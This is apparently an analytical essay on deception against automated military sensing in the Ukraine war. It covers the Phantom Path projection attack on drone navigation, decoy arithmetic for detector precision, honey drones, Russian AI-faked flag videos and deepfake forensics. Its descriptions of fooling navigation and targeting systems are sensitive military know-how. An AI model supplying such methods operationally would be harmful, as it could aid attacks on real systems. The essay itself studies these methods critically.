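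The team called their method the Phantom Path Attack. They pointed a stationary camera at a white screen between 0.8 and 1.3 metres away and projected abstract black-and-white patterns onto it for 30 seconds at a time, by day and by night. At 0.8 metres, at night, the program's estimate of the camera's position shifted by 252 metres. At 1.3 metres the shifts were smaller but still exceeded 120 metres. A checkerboard pattern caused no shift because the program couldn't find usable corners in it and never started.

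The 252 metres is therefore an error in a calculation, not the distance any drone flew off course. In a simulation of the same set-up, the largest shift was 125 metres. The effect there generally weakened once the screen filled less than about half of the picture, and the program often lost track of its position altogether.

The drone existed only in simulation. It took off in a virtual warehouse, 60 metres from a screen measuring 9 by 12 metres, and followed a route 3 metres above the floor. As the screen filled more of its view, the program calculated that the drone was too high, and the controls steered it down. Ebine and colleagues report that it dropped about 70 metres below its starting point, although they give about 60 in their conclusion. The simulation supports the claim that false motion can steer a drone into a crash, but the distances mean little because a drone in a real warehouse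 would have hit the floor within the first few metres.

Ebine and colleagues acknowledge most of the other limits. An attacker would have to know the route and the navigation software, and the real projection worked from only about a metre away. They tested one program with a simplified model of flight, and commercial drones may filter out such errors or combine the camera with other sensors. They consider the method unlikely to work outdoors, where drones probably don't rely on ORB-SLAM3, so it probably wouldn't work against most of the drones over Ukraine.

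The patterns didn't come from a generative model or depict anything, but the experiment suggests that checking several frames won't always expose a fake. The patterns slid steadily in one direction, so each frame reinforced the error from the last, and the program built up a long false path. A smoothly moving generated truck could similarly mislead a tracker that favors smooth, persistent motion, though Ebine and colleagues didn't test one.

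### The missing test

There appears to be no public study of how a fielded targeting system responds to generated aerial video. The closest experiments used still aerial images, driving video from cameras near the ground, mostly close-up views of military vehicles, or projected patterns that misled navigation instead of detection.

A direct test would take real clips of trucks, similar clips with generated trucks and clips with no trucks, compress them all the same way, and run one detector and tracker on them at the threshold the unit uses. Suppose the system accepted 70 of 100 real trucks, 56 of 100 generated ones and 5 of 100 empty clips. It would then be 80% as likely to accept a generated truck as a real one. These numbers are invented, and no published experiment has measured the real ones for any military system.

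Independent laboratories could run a version of this test with open detectors and public drone footage. An army could go further by testing its own software. Ukraine has the detector, the battlefield frames and a strong reason to run the test, but publishing the results would show Russia how good its fakes need to be.

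## How false targets lower confidence in real ones

Every false truck on a duty officer's list makes the real trucks on it a little less believable. Precision, the share of reported targets that are real, measures that loss. An army that had measured how often its detector accepts fakes could calculate how much a given number of them would lower precision.

### Adding decoys to the arithmetic

Suppose each clip shows one real target, one decoy or neither, and the detector reports at most one target per clip. Let *p* be the share of clips with a real target and *d* the share with a decoy, so the share with neither is 1 − *p* − *d*. The detector reports a share *r* of the real targets (its recall), a target in a share *a* of the empty clips (its false-alarm rate), and a share *q* of the decoys as real. Decoys need a separate rate from empty clips because people build them to be mistaken for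 targets. The same arithmetic applies to a generated truck in a false clip.

Out of *N* clips, the detector reports *Nrp* real targets, *Na*(1 − *p* − *d*) empty clips and *Nqd* decoys. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of all three, and *N* cancels:

*precision* = *rp* / (*rp* + *a*(1 − *p* − *d*) + *qd*)

In an invented example, a reconnaissance unit collects 10,000 clips, of which 100 show a real target. Its detector has a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.002, so it flags 80 clips with real targets and about 20 empty ones, a precision of about 80%. The enemy then puts out 100 decoys, which appear in 100 previously empty clips. The detector flags 60% of these, and precision falls to about 50%. The unit responds by raising the score threshold, which lowers recall to 0.6, the false-alarm rate to 0.0005 and the share of decoys flagged to 40%.

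| | Real targets reported | Empty clips reported | Decoys reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, usual threshold | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| No decoys, higher threshold | 60 | 5 | 0 | 92% |
| 100 decoys, usual threshold | 80 | 20 | 60 | 50% |
| 100 decoys, higher threshold | 60 | 5 | 40 | 57% |

Raising the threshold recovers only 7 of the 30 points of precision lost and removes 20 real targets, or one in four. Without decoys, the same change would have brought precision to 92%, because most ordinary errors have low scores and the higher threshold removes three quarters of them. It removes only a third of the decoys, whose scores are similar to those of real targets.

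Even if the detector never reported a target in an empty clip (*a* = 0), decoys would limit its precision. The ratio of real targets to decoys among its reports would be (*r*/*q*) × (*p*/*d*), so moving the threshold would improve precision only if it raised *r*/*q*, which here rises from 1.33 to 1.5. If the decoys were as convincing as real targets, *q* would equal *r* at every threshold, and precision could never exceed *p*/(*p* + *d*), which is 50% in this example.

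Decoys lower the precision of a good detector more than that of a poor one. If the false-alarm rate were 0.02 instead of 0.002, precision would start at 29%, and 100 decoys would lower it to 24%. The first decoys also lower precision more than later ones. Another 100 would cut the better detector's precision from 50% to about 36%, a loss of 14 points, compared with 30 for the first 100.

The formula assumes that decoys don't change recall, but a dummy in the open beside a well-hidden launcher, like the ones Ukraine's 42nd Brigade described, may also draw attention away from the launcher and so lower *r*. The numbers put into the formula can also be misleading. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tests ready-made detectors on a new military dataset, and merges cars, buses, tanks and trucks into a single "vehicle" class so that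 it can assess models trained on civilian footage. That is reasonable for comparing models, but it counts a box around a bus as correct, when for a unit choosing targets the same box is a false alarm that could kill the passengers.

### An overcount, a queue and wasted ammunition

At first the unit may not know about the decoys. It receives about 160 reports instead of 100 and still believes that 80% of them are real and that its detector finds 80% of all targets. It would therefore estimate about 160 enemy vehicles in the area, when the true number is 100. This is misleading deception, since the unit is confident in a false estimate. Russia's claims about destroyed Patriot systems may include this kind of overcount.

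Once the unit learns about the decoys, it knows that about half its reports are false but not which half, and it may begin to distrust genuine footage as well.

A person has to review each report, and a decoy takes as long to examine as a real truck. If a review takes three minutes on average, the 100 reports take five hours and the 160 reports take eight. The delay grows faster than the workload. Suppose the reports arrive at random over ten hours and one analyst can review 20 an hour. If review times also vary at random, a standard result for queues gives the average time from a report's arrival to the end of its review:

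*average time* = 1 / (*reviews possible per hour* − *reports arriving per hour*)

With 10 reports an hour, the delay is 6 minutes, and with 16 it is 15 minutes. A truck driving at 36 kilometres per hour covers 3.6 kilometres in 6 minutes and 9 kilometres in 15, so the unit may confirm a real target and find that it has gone. With about 170 decoys, reports would arrive as fast as the analyst could review them, and the queue would keep growing. A second analyst would shorten it but would have to come from other work. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* lists disrupting the enemy's targeting cycle among the benefits of deception, and a longer queue is one way deception could do this.

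If the reviewers can't recognise the decoys, the unit also wastes ammunition. Suppose it has 50 drones, sends one after each of 50 reports and always hits. It would destroy about 40 real targets if there were no decoys, but with decoys it would destroy 25 at the usual threshold and 29 at the higher one. A unit with 200 drones would do better to keep the usual threshold and hit 80 real targets instead of 60, but neither threshold restores what the unit could do before the decoys appeared.

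The unit may also misread the cause of the problem. The Atlantic Council warns that as military AI systems become more complex, foreign interference becomes difficult to distinguish from ordinary failure. Precision might fall from 80% to 50% because the enemy has put out decoys, or because snow has changed the look of the landscape. More training images would probably fix the snow problem, but they would fix the decoy problem only if someone had already identified the decoys in them.

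### Maurin's two tests

Lower precision harms the observer, but the deception may still not have been worth the effort. Maurin (2026) proposes two tests for this in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*. The adversary should spend more on engaging a decoy than the deceiver spent on it, and the deception should give the deceiver's own forces freedom of action.

Édouard Maurin worked in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk. On the night of 5 January 2025, his side did not know whether it still held a trench that its soldiers were due to occupy the next day. It knew the Russians were listening to its radio, so Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone with a thermal camera showed two figures leaving a bunker to check the trench, along with a third, unarmed person who seemed to be their prisoner. The call had revealed who held the trench, with no loss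 to his side. Maurin says his side later pretended to hold some positions while it evacuated survivors from others, an example of what he means by freedom of action.

This field evidence comes from one participant and concerns soldiers who believed a radio call. Maurin argues that deception should now also target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, including its speed. He says that he is proposing the effect on automated classifiers and has not observed it, and that not every targeting chain is automated. These caveats are useful because he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops electronic decoys, and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

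He illustrates the cost test with air defence. Since 2024 Russia has launched unarmed foam and wooden decoy drones alongside its armed ones. The decoys carry a lens that makes them look similar to the armed drones on radar, and according to press reports he cites, they made up half of the drones in these attacks. If the defenders couldn't tell the two kinds apart at all, at most half of what they shot at would be armed, which is the formula's 50% ceiling. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars.

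The result of the test depends heavily on what the defender fires. Each decoy flies once, so the defender spends on average *q* times the price of an interceptor on it. A $10,000 decoy breaks even against a $500,000 missile if the defender fires at only 2% of the decoys. Ukraine now also has the Sting, an interceptor drone that costs $2,500. Against the Sting, a $10,000 decoy would lose money even if the defender fired at every one, unless each took more than four Stings to bring down. Decoys can also use up the defender's stock of interceptors, even when it could easily afford more.

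The reconnaissance unit's decoys could lower precision and still fail both tests. If an analyst recognised all 60 decoys that the detector had accepted, the enemy would have built and placed 100 dummies to waste three hours of one person's time. That would be worthwhile only if those three hours let the enemy move something important. Maurin concedes that the worst outcome for a decoy is to use up some analyst attention or computing capacity before it is rejected, and he calls even this effect a hypothesis.

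Generated footage avoids the cost of building decoy trucks, and Meier suggests that synthetic images of real military equipment could act as a "force multiplier". But the deceiver also has to get the footage in front of the adversary, and one who has broken into a feed may lose that access as soon as the adversary notices one fake. If the deceiver uses the access to show only a few phantom trucks, it could be the most expensive part of the operation.

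Maurin says both tests can be measured. Prices are easy to compare, at least afterwards, but freedom of action is much harder to measure. A fair comparison would count the vehicles that got through on the same road with and without decoys, in similar weather and with similar numbers of enemy drones overhead, but he doesn't report one.

### Whether AI favours the deceiver

The best-known argument that false targets lower confidence in real ones predates today's video generators. In *Military Deception: AI's Killer App?* (2019), Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal, then researchers at the US research organisation RAND, argued that AI would help those who hide at least as much as those who search. They were challenging a long-standing belief among US planners that better sensors and computers would eventually reveal everything on the battlefield.

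Geist and Blumenthal's central argument is that an army has better data on its own forces than an observer does. It can study its own tanks, radars and radio traffic as thoroughly as it likes, and use what it learns to produce convincing imitations. The observer has only noisy, incomplete recordings, some of which may be false. Geist and Blumenthal imagined "fog of war machines", software that would plan deception automatically. For imitating military equipment, they pointed to the technique behind the deepfakes of the time, in which one network generates fakes, another tries to identify them, and each improves by competing with the other.

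They also expected software that recognises fakes to be of little help, because it needs genuine examples for comparison. A deceiver could withhold these, or add signs of fakery to its genuine radio traffic to mislead the observer about what genuine traffic looks like.

Third, they questioned whether combining many sensors would solve the problem. Software that merges reports from several sources must match the reports that refer to the same object, and it relies on approximations because the number of possible combinations grows so quickly. These approximations sometimes give wrong answers even with good data, and a deceiver might learn to provoke the errors. All such software also depends on built-in assumptions. If its designers assumed that nobody would tow a wooden launcher with a real truck, it will give the wrong answer when somebody does.

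Geist and Blumenthal particularly favoured ambiguity. They described a generated picture that looked like a room at first glance but contained no recognisable object, and asked whether an army could create the same confusion on a battlefield with decoys, false radio traffic and oddly arranged real equipment. This is the weakest part of their case when applied to video detectors. A detector trained on trucks and tanks may report nothing in a scene that resembles neither, so the scene would confuse only the people who looked at the footage. Fake trucks plausible enough to clear the detector's threshold would probably do more damage.

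Their argument about data also has a gap. A deceiver knows its own equipment well but not the enemy's detector, so it can't measure *q*. In the technique they described, the generator improves only by testing its fakes against the second network, which may accept different things from the enemy's detector. The observer can't easily measure *q* either until it has caught enough decoys to test its software on.

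Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), including Geist, return to this idea in a RAND report on AI and warfare. According to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*, they argue that the fog of war might grow thicker even if AI can merge satellite images, radar and intercepted signals faster than any analyst. Their version of a fog of war machine would coordinate swarms of autonomous decoys. They also expect AI to make large numbers of robots more affordable, which would make it cheaper to raise *d*. Because Geist also contributed to the 2019 argument, the report is better read as a development of it than as independent support. Both works are analyses, and neither tests a deception against a working detector.

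Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, by contrast expects AI to make forces harder to hide because it can take in so much information at once. In the excerpt from his *Four Battlegrounds* that accompanies *Hyperwar*, he concludes that this will make camouflage, deception and decoys more valuable, so the two positions partly agree. An army that can no longer hide its trucks has more reason to add decoy trucks. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* similarly describes AI as better and faster than people at finding things in a cluttered scene, but easy to fool.

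The observer's strongest replies are retraining and additional sensors. Maurin notes that a fake may succeed when the observer first meets it, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will label it as fake. If retraining cut the share of decoys accepted as real from 60% to 10% and changed nothing else, precision in the worked example would recover from 50% to 73%. That gain would last until the deceiver built a different decoy.

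A second sensor could work even better. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real targets that the detector reports but only 20% of the decoys and 10% of the empty clips, and that its errors are unrelated to the detector's. Precision would rise to about 84%, slightly higher than before the decoys arrived, while losing 8 real targets instead of the 20 lost by raising the threshold. The second sensor helps so much because it responds to something the decoys don't imitate. If the enemy heated its decoys so that a thermal camera confirmed 80% of them, precision would be only about 60%.

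Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* points out that the more data a military decision-support system takes in, the more useful it becomes, but also the more openings it offers for false data, especially when it mixes military intelligence with commercial and public material. It reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to intercepted signals and public data led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Nothing in that account suggests that anyone planted false data, so the incident is an example of a mistaken conclusion from combined sources, not of deception.

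The observer seems to have the advantage when it has several independent sensors and can label new decoys quickly. The deceiver seems to have the advantage when the observer relies on a single video feed, or when the decoys change faster than the observer can retrain its models. That probably favours deception in the first days of an operation and detection in a long war over the same ground. Geist and Blumenthal also note that commanders have often hesitated to divert effort from fighting to a plan that may fail, and an exposed deception can be worse than none. Alexander and Burlison, in the Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, say that US Army air defence units lack decoys and the training to use them, and that the officers with authority to approve them are too far from the front.

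### Honey drones in simulation

Software that plans deception against an opponent who adapts exists, at least in simulation. A team led from Virginia Tech and partly funded by the US Army's research laboratory designed one such system to protect surveillance drones from denial-of-service attacks, which overload a drone with messages until it can't work or crashes. *Cyber Deception for Mission Surveillance via Hypergame-Theoretic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a fleet in which 15 drones survey and 5 "honey drones" act as decoys. The honey drones transmit more strongly than the others, so an attacker who prefers strong signals attacks them first. They are also made to look as if they have security weaknesses, but are set up to survive an attack and report how it arrived.

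Stronger signals attract more attacks but drain the batteries, while signals that are too weak break up the fleet's network. The software therefore has to keep choosing a signal level, while the simulated attacker chooses which signals to attack. The team models this with hypergame theory, a form of game theory in which each player may have a different and mistaken view of the game. Roughly, a player values each option as follows, where *g* is its uncertainty between 0 and 1:

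*value* = (1 − *g*) × *expected result* + *g* × *result if the opponent does its worst*

If an option yields 10 points on the player's current beliefs and 2 in the worst case, it is worth 8 to a player with *g* = 0.25 and 4 to one with *g* = 0.75. Uncertainty therefore makes players in the model more cautious, which is the intended effect of ambiguity deception in war. The software starts with choices based on this calculation and then improves them by trial and error. An earlier version of the work, *Deception in Drone Surveillance Missions* (2023), had used game theory and trial-and-error learning separately.

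The simulated fleet had to survey a square 750 metres on each side, divided into 25 cells. The team ran each scenario 100 times and measured the share of cells completed. Fleets with honey drones completed up to twice as much of the mission as fleets that used existing defences without decoys. Fleets using the new software completed over 95% against an attacker that never changed its strategy, but less against attackers that adapted. One of the rival defences protected its drones by shutting down their functions under attack, so they hovered over the area without surveying it. Similarly, a detector with a very high threshold can avoid false reports but find almost nothing.

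Not all of the doubling can be credited to deception. The honey drones also relayed messages between the other drones, which kept the network connected, and their reports helped the fleet block further attacks. The designers had programmed the simulated attacker to choose targets by signal strength, so a decoy with a strong signal was bound to attract it to some degree. A real attacker might choose targets by other criteria.

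Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the method on physical drones and that the settings their software learned wouldn't transfer directly to real operations. They also assume that the defender can estimate the attacker's uncertainty, though in practice the defender may not know it. The simulated attacker doesn't analyze images, so the results don't provide a value of *q* for a wooden truck or a generated one.

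## What fabricated video does to analysts and commanders

Unlike a simulated attacker, whose beliefs are programmed, analysts and commanders have hopes, deadlines and superiors that affect which footage they accept. The best-documented generated video from the front in Ukraine exploited these influences. If it misled anyone, those people may have included Russia's own leaders.

### Flags in villages that Russia did not hold

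People who map the war in Ukraine from public footage treat flag-raisings as a sign of who holds a place. Russian units exploited this before they used AI. UNITED24 Media's *Five-Meter-Tall Russians Go to War* describes small groups slipping between Ukrainian positions, unfurling a flag for a drone's camera, and then fleeing or, more often, dying soon afterwards. ISW, a Washington think tank, dates the practice to at least September 2025. The footage was genuine but misleading, because soldiers can briefly raise a flag in a village without controlling it.

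In 2026 some Russian units and military bloggers began using generative models to add a man and a flag to real drone footage of a village, instead of filming a real soldier there. ISW counted at least 35 suspect clips between 1 June and 30 August, with 8 in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. Commercial detection software rated at least 10 of them as altered, with high confidence. The evidence against the others is weaker, but ISW thinks the true total is higher because the software misses some alterations that a trained observer can see.

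The start date is uncertain too. In its September study, ISW says it first saw such a clip on 11 June, but UNITED24 Media quotes an ISW assessment from 11 May that describes AI-generated flag-raisings in several areas. Part of the rise from 8 clips to 14 may be due to analysts looking harder.

One of the most closely examined clips appeared on 27 July on Divgen, a Telegram channel with more than 75,000 subscribers. The post claimed that soldiers of Russia's 127th Regiment had taken Bilyi Kolodiaz, a settlement in Kharkiv region. According to The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains*, the open-source research project GeoConfirmed concluded that someone had added a soldier to a reconnaissance drone's video. Partway through, the soldier vanishes for no visible reason, and then a flag does too. Another researcher compared the clip with a satellite image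 and found that the man would have been about 3 metres wide. DeepState, a Ukrainian project that maps the front, still showed the settlement under Ukrainian control.

Checking the location didn't expose the clip, because the background really was Bilyi Kolodiaz. ISW thinks Russian sources probably film front-line villages specifically to give the models reference material, and several bloggers have published maps with their clips to help viewers confirm the place. A correct location shows where the drone flew but not who was on the ground, so analysts had to examine the inserted figure and compare the claim with other evidence about the front line.

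Proving that the video was edited doesn't settle who held Bilyi Kolodiaz. *Victorii false ale Rusiei*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian account of a Financial Times investigation, says that analysts' maps showed parts of the village changing hands repeatedly. Russian soldiers may well have been there at some point, though probably not at the time claimed.

Other clips contained similar mistakes. A flag melted into a roof in Mykolaipillya, and a soldier in Khrystoforivka disappeared from the head down. The makers pan, zoom and cut so that the figure stays in view only briefly. Ruslan Leviev, who heads the open-source group Conflict Intelligence Team, told the Financial Times that a model used well can already produce clips without such flaws. If he is right, analysts are mostly counting the careless fakes and have accepted an unknown number of good ones.

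In mid-August, after Ukraine announced that it had liberated 26 villages, a Russian blogger responded with a large batch of flag videos. UNN's *Russia uses AI to portray "successes" at the front* reports ISW's judgement that some were probably generated or altered with AI, while others were older footage presented as new.

All these clips were meant for people, not machine vision. Their makers posted them on Telegram, where a targeting system would not normally look for video, and a detector would at most have marked a person. Only a viewer who knows what a flag means would conclude that Russia held the village. No one has publicly reported running a military detector on the clips. But they show that people in a war already insert generated objects into real aerial footage, and the same method could put a truck on a road.

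Fabricated videos may be starting to show strikes as well as flags. According to *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026), a Russian blogger posted a clip on 15 November that supposedly showed an artillery strike in Druzhkivka, and ISW cited it as AI-doctored. A fake strike is more relevant to a targeting staff than a fake flag, because officers use footage of one strike to decide whether to order another.

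### What reached the Kremlin

The Financial Times published its investigation on 9 November 2026. Its main example is Dobropillia, a town in Donetsk region. Russian commanders told Vladimir Putin in mid-October that they had captured it. Shortly afterwards, the defence ministry released a montage of drone footage in which soldiers wave flags among the ruins. In one shot the flag suddenly appears attached to its pole by the opposite edge, which Leviev says neither compression nor a sensor fault can explain. Ukrainian troops still held positions in the town almost three weeks after Putin announced its capture.

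The montage is good evidence that the ministry published altered footage, though it is unclear who altered it. But it provides little evidence that the footage deceived Putin, because his commanders had made their claim before the ministry released it. They could have shown him the video privately, but there is no report that they did. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026) also cites Ukrainian officials who say pairs of Russian infantry still slip into villages around Dobropillia to film themselves with flags, so some of the footage behind such claims may be real.

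The claim that false reports shaped orders comes from one unnamed person, whom The Daily Beast's *Putin Humiliated as His Troops Are Caught Faking Victories* describes as familiar with Putin's thinking. In this person's account, an officer who says he has captured a settlement shows it off to his colonel, who shows it off to a general, and so on up to the General Staff and the president. By then the troops have retreated, but the next orders assume they still hold the settlement and tell them to attack the one beyond it, which causes heavy losses on both sides.

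This is plausible, and it would be a damaging case of misleading deception, though the army would have deceived itself. Each of the gatekeepers, in Daniel and Herbig's sense, had a reason to pass on good news. But the person doesn't identify a battle or order, and the published quotation describes officers boasting but doesn't mention video. The defence ministry didn't immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

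Inflated reports were also reaching Putin before the clips became common. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that his military and security services had led him to believe he could win the war outright. That report also relied on unnamed officials, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian generals painting 'winning war' for Putin*. Euromaidan Press' *Putin clings to phantom victories as generals feed him battlefield fiction* (2025) gives the example of Kupiansk, where Ukraine's president appeared only days after a Russian commander had received Moscow's highest military honour for "liberating" the town. Generated video may therefore have added apparent proof to claims that would have reached Putin anyway.

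Ukrainian military observer Kostyantyn Mashovets, cited by ISW, reported in March 2026 that the command of Russia's 29th Army had investigated its 36th Brigade and found that the unit had exaggerated how much ground it controlled. After 1 June, a blogger's suspect videos credited the same brigade with seizing seven settlements more than 10 kilometres beyond the Russian front line. In July, a Russian pro-war channel wrote that a commander in the Southern Military District had long hidden lost ground by sending flag videos to his superiors, who caught him when a soldier's legs in one video didn't touch the ground. The channel didn't publish that video, so this remains an anecdote.

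The dismissals over the Bilyi Kolodiaz clip are harder to interpret. The source that ISW cites reported on 30 July that the general in charge of Russia's northern forces had removed a battalion commander and the regiment's commander. If so, he had recognised the clip as fake within three days. Yet on 3 August the defence ministry announced that Russia had "liberated" the settlement, while Ukraine said the Russians were still 10 kilometres away. Either the report of the dismissals is wrong, or the ministry repeated a claim that the general had reason to doubt.

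ISW suggests that the clips are meant to convince superiors that a unit has met the Kremlin's deadlines and to make exaggerated claims more credible to the public. It attributes them to particular units and bloggers rather than a central programme, although the ministry and state media have shared some of them.

Foreign governments are a third possible audience. On 3 July Putin held a staged meeting at which he greatly exaggerated Russian advances in Kostyantynivka, and at least four suspect flag videos from the town appeared that day and the next. On 4 July, according to his aide Yuriy Ushakov, Putin stressed the town's capture in a call with Donald Trump. The clips may have made the claim more convincing, but there is no public evidence that anyone in Washington relied on them.

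### One news video in a NATO experiment

In late 2025, Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, helped run an experiment to test whether fake video changes decisions. Its partners were two NATO bodies, Allied Command Transformation and the NATO Communications and Information Agency. According to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness*, which relies on the company's own post, experienced military planners worked through a scenario involving a fictional region called Valkenvania. They had to distinguish accurate situation reports and trustworthy analytical tools from hostile tools and deepfakes that the company had designed.

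The company says that the planners repeatedly ignored accurate reporting in favour of a single fabricated news video, and ordered military action because of it. If so, the video changed the actions of people whose task was to look for fakes. None of the detector experiments has tested whether fabricated video changes what people do.

The published account doesn't give the number of planners or how many of them ordered the action, and there appears to be no public report from NATO. The most important omission is that the account mentions no control group. Suppose 12 of 20 planners order an attack after seeing the video. The video has made little difference if 10 of another 20 order one without seeing it, perhaps because the scenario already looks threatening, but a large difference if only 2 do. A third group could read the same false story as text, which would show whether the planners were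 responding to the video itself or to the story it told.

Reality Defender, which sells automated deepfake detection, concludes that armies urgently need it. The company also says that the result was not due to a failure of training, but it can't know that because the experiment didn't compare trained and untrained planners. The fake was a news report, so the experiment doesn't show how planners would treat generated reconnaissance footage.

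### Telling real from generated by eye

More rigorous evidence exists on the narrower question of whether people can recognise generated media at all. CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, from late October 2024, describes a study in which nearly 1,300 North Americans aged 18 to 85 judged whether images, sound and video were authentic. They were right 51.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. They scored 49% on images, 51% on silent video, 54% on sound alone and 55% on video with sound. Silent video is the closest match to drone footage, which usually has no sound.

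An average accuracy near 50% can result from two opposite errors. If half the items are genuine, a viewer who believes everything scores 50%, and so does one who believes nothing. In a targeting staff, the first viewer would waste drones on generated trucks and the second would let real trucks drive past.

The participants were members of the public. They did worse on clips in languages they didn't speak fluently, which suggests that familiarity helps, so an analyst who watches aerial footage of roads every day might do better. But generators have improved since 2024, and a truck a few pixels wide offers far fewer clues than a face.

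CSIS also judged that adversaries had so far made only limited use of synthetic media in military operations. Its two main examples targeted large audiences. One was a generated video of Volodymyr Zelensky telling his troops to surrender. In the other, hackers used Russian radio and television networks to broadcast a generated Putin declaring martial law, and some people evacuated. The second case is the closest to replacing a surveillance feed with generated content, but the hackers replaced a public broadcast.

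### Doubting genuine footage

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, they can dismiss genuine footage more easily, whether they honestly doubt it or find it inconvenient. CSIS reports that both sides in the war between Israel and Hamas have often called real footage fake. It also cites research showing that Russia's use of AI deception has made Ukrainians more sceptical of everything they see online. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot and Alimardani, 2026) argues that generative AI lets every side in a war replace documented reality with permanent doubt.

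Russian bloggers have accused Ukrainian troops of publishing AI-made videos from the front, though this is unconfirmed. The suspicion has some basis, because in December 2025 DeepState accused a Ukrainian unit, the 425th Assault Regiment, of altering a picture from Pokrovsk so that Russian soldiers with a Russian flag appeared to be Ukrainians with a Ukrainian one. A case like this makes false accusations against genuine footage easier to believe.

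Russia's fake videos have also damaged trust among its own supporters. The influential pro-war channel Rybar has complained that neural networks are now "liberating" villages. When a Russian unit does capture a village, its flag video may no longer convince anyone, including its own headquarters.

Distrust can also spread to ordinary flaws in genuine video. Analysts exposed several fakes by noticing that a soldier vanished, but a soldier can also seem to vanish in real footage if he steps behind a tree while a weak radio link is dropping frames and the picture is frozen. An analyst who has learned to treat every disappearance as a sign of AI will reject some real footage.

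A targeting cell, the staff who turn sightings into strikes, usually responds to doubt by getting a second look before firing, which takes time. In a hypothetical case where a cell receives 100 sightings, the second look exposes every fake, but a third of the real targets move away before the second drone arrives.

| | Wasted strikes avoided | Real targets lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 sightings are fake | 10 | 30 |
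| 40 of the 100 sightings are fake | 40 | 20 |

In general, if *f* is the share of sightings that are fake and *m* the share of real targets that escape during the delay, checking everything avoids more wasted strikes than it loses targets only when

*f* > *m* / (1 + *m*)

With *m* at one third, the break-even point is 25%. A cell that has seen a few well-publicised fakes may believe that *f* is 40% when it is really 10%, and will then give up 30 targets to save 10 drones. This harm is separate from the precision lost to decoys, because it depends on how many fakes the cell fears rather than how many exist. The enemy could achieve this form of ambiguity deception with a handful of clips.

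The calculation assumes that a wasted strike is no worse than a missed target. If a false sighting could lead the cell to fire on civilians, checking is worth the delay at a much lower *f*. There appears to be no public evidence that any targeting cell has changed its rules because of generated video, so the size of the practical effect is unknown.

A cell could save time by requiring a second look only for footage of doubtful origin, such as a clip from Telegram, and acting immediately on what its own drones film. It would still be vulnerable to physical decoys and feed substitution.

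## Recognising generated video from its content

A targeting cell that doubts a clip could also run software that estimates from the clip's content whether a model generated it, which would be quicker than sending a second drone. The software would not help against a wooden decoy launcher, because footage of one is genuine. It might detect a generated clip from social media or an archive, or a feed that someone had replaced with generated video.

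Researchers use "detector" both for programs that recognise generated video and for programs that mark trucks, so "forensic tool" is a less confusing name for the first kind. A forensic tool gives each clip a score and flags it as generated if the score exceeds a threshold. Its false-alarm rate is the share of genuine clips that it flags.

### Noise, motion and plausibility

Some tools measure traces too faint to see. Video generators tend to leave regular patterns in the finest detail, both when they repeatedly remove noise and when they enlarge a compressed working copy into full frames. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) shows a generated frame with faint edges scattered across sky and smoke, which should be smooth. WaveRep, the best-performing tool of this kind in the paper's tests, responds to such patterns. A related method has a generative model rebuild the clip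 and examines the errors in the copy. Other tools judge each frame separately, using features from a general-purpose image model.

A second approach compares frames with one another. A tool called D3 converts each frame into a list of numbers describing its content, then measures their acceleration, meaning how much the change from one frame to the next varies over the clip. If one of those numbers runs 10, 12, 14, 16, it rises by 2 each time and its acceleration is zero. If it runs 10, 13, 12, 16, the changes are 3, −1 and 4, so the acceleration goes from −4 to 5. Acceleration tends to differ between real and generated clips, and D3 uses this difference to identify generated video without any training on fakes.

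Vision-language models, which take in video and answer in words, can judge whether a scene makes sense. They could in principle notice that a soldier vanishes or that a flag changes sides on its pole, but they often miss small details. Tan, Lan and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *VideoVeritas*. They first trained a model to follow small objects through real videos and to count shapes pasted into the frames, then trained it on 10,000 clips to tell real video from generated. Adding the first stage raised its accuracy on the team's hardest test set from 77.8% to 80.9%.

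Researchers usually summarise a tool's performance by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of fakes caught against the false-alarm rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine clip, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUC below 0.5 means the tool tends to score genuine clips as more artificial than fakes.

### High scores on familiar clips

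*Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents AIGVDBench, one of the most varied benchmarks, which has more than 440,000 videos, including fakes from 31 generators. The team tested 33 models as detectors, training the conventional ones only on fakes from Open-Sora and then testing them on the other generators. Nearly all the conventional detectors recognised Open-Sora's clips almost perfectly. On clips from the 20 open-source generators, the best averaged an AUC of 0.92 and the weakest 0.66. On the 11 commercial or otherwise closed generators, the best reached 0.94, but many dropped to between 0.5 and 0.7.

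Vision-language models with no special training did much worse. Their accuracy on the open-source generators ranged from 33% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. One reached 75% on the closed generators, but none of the others exceeded 58%.

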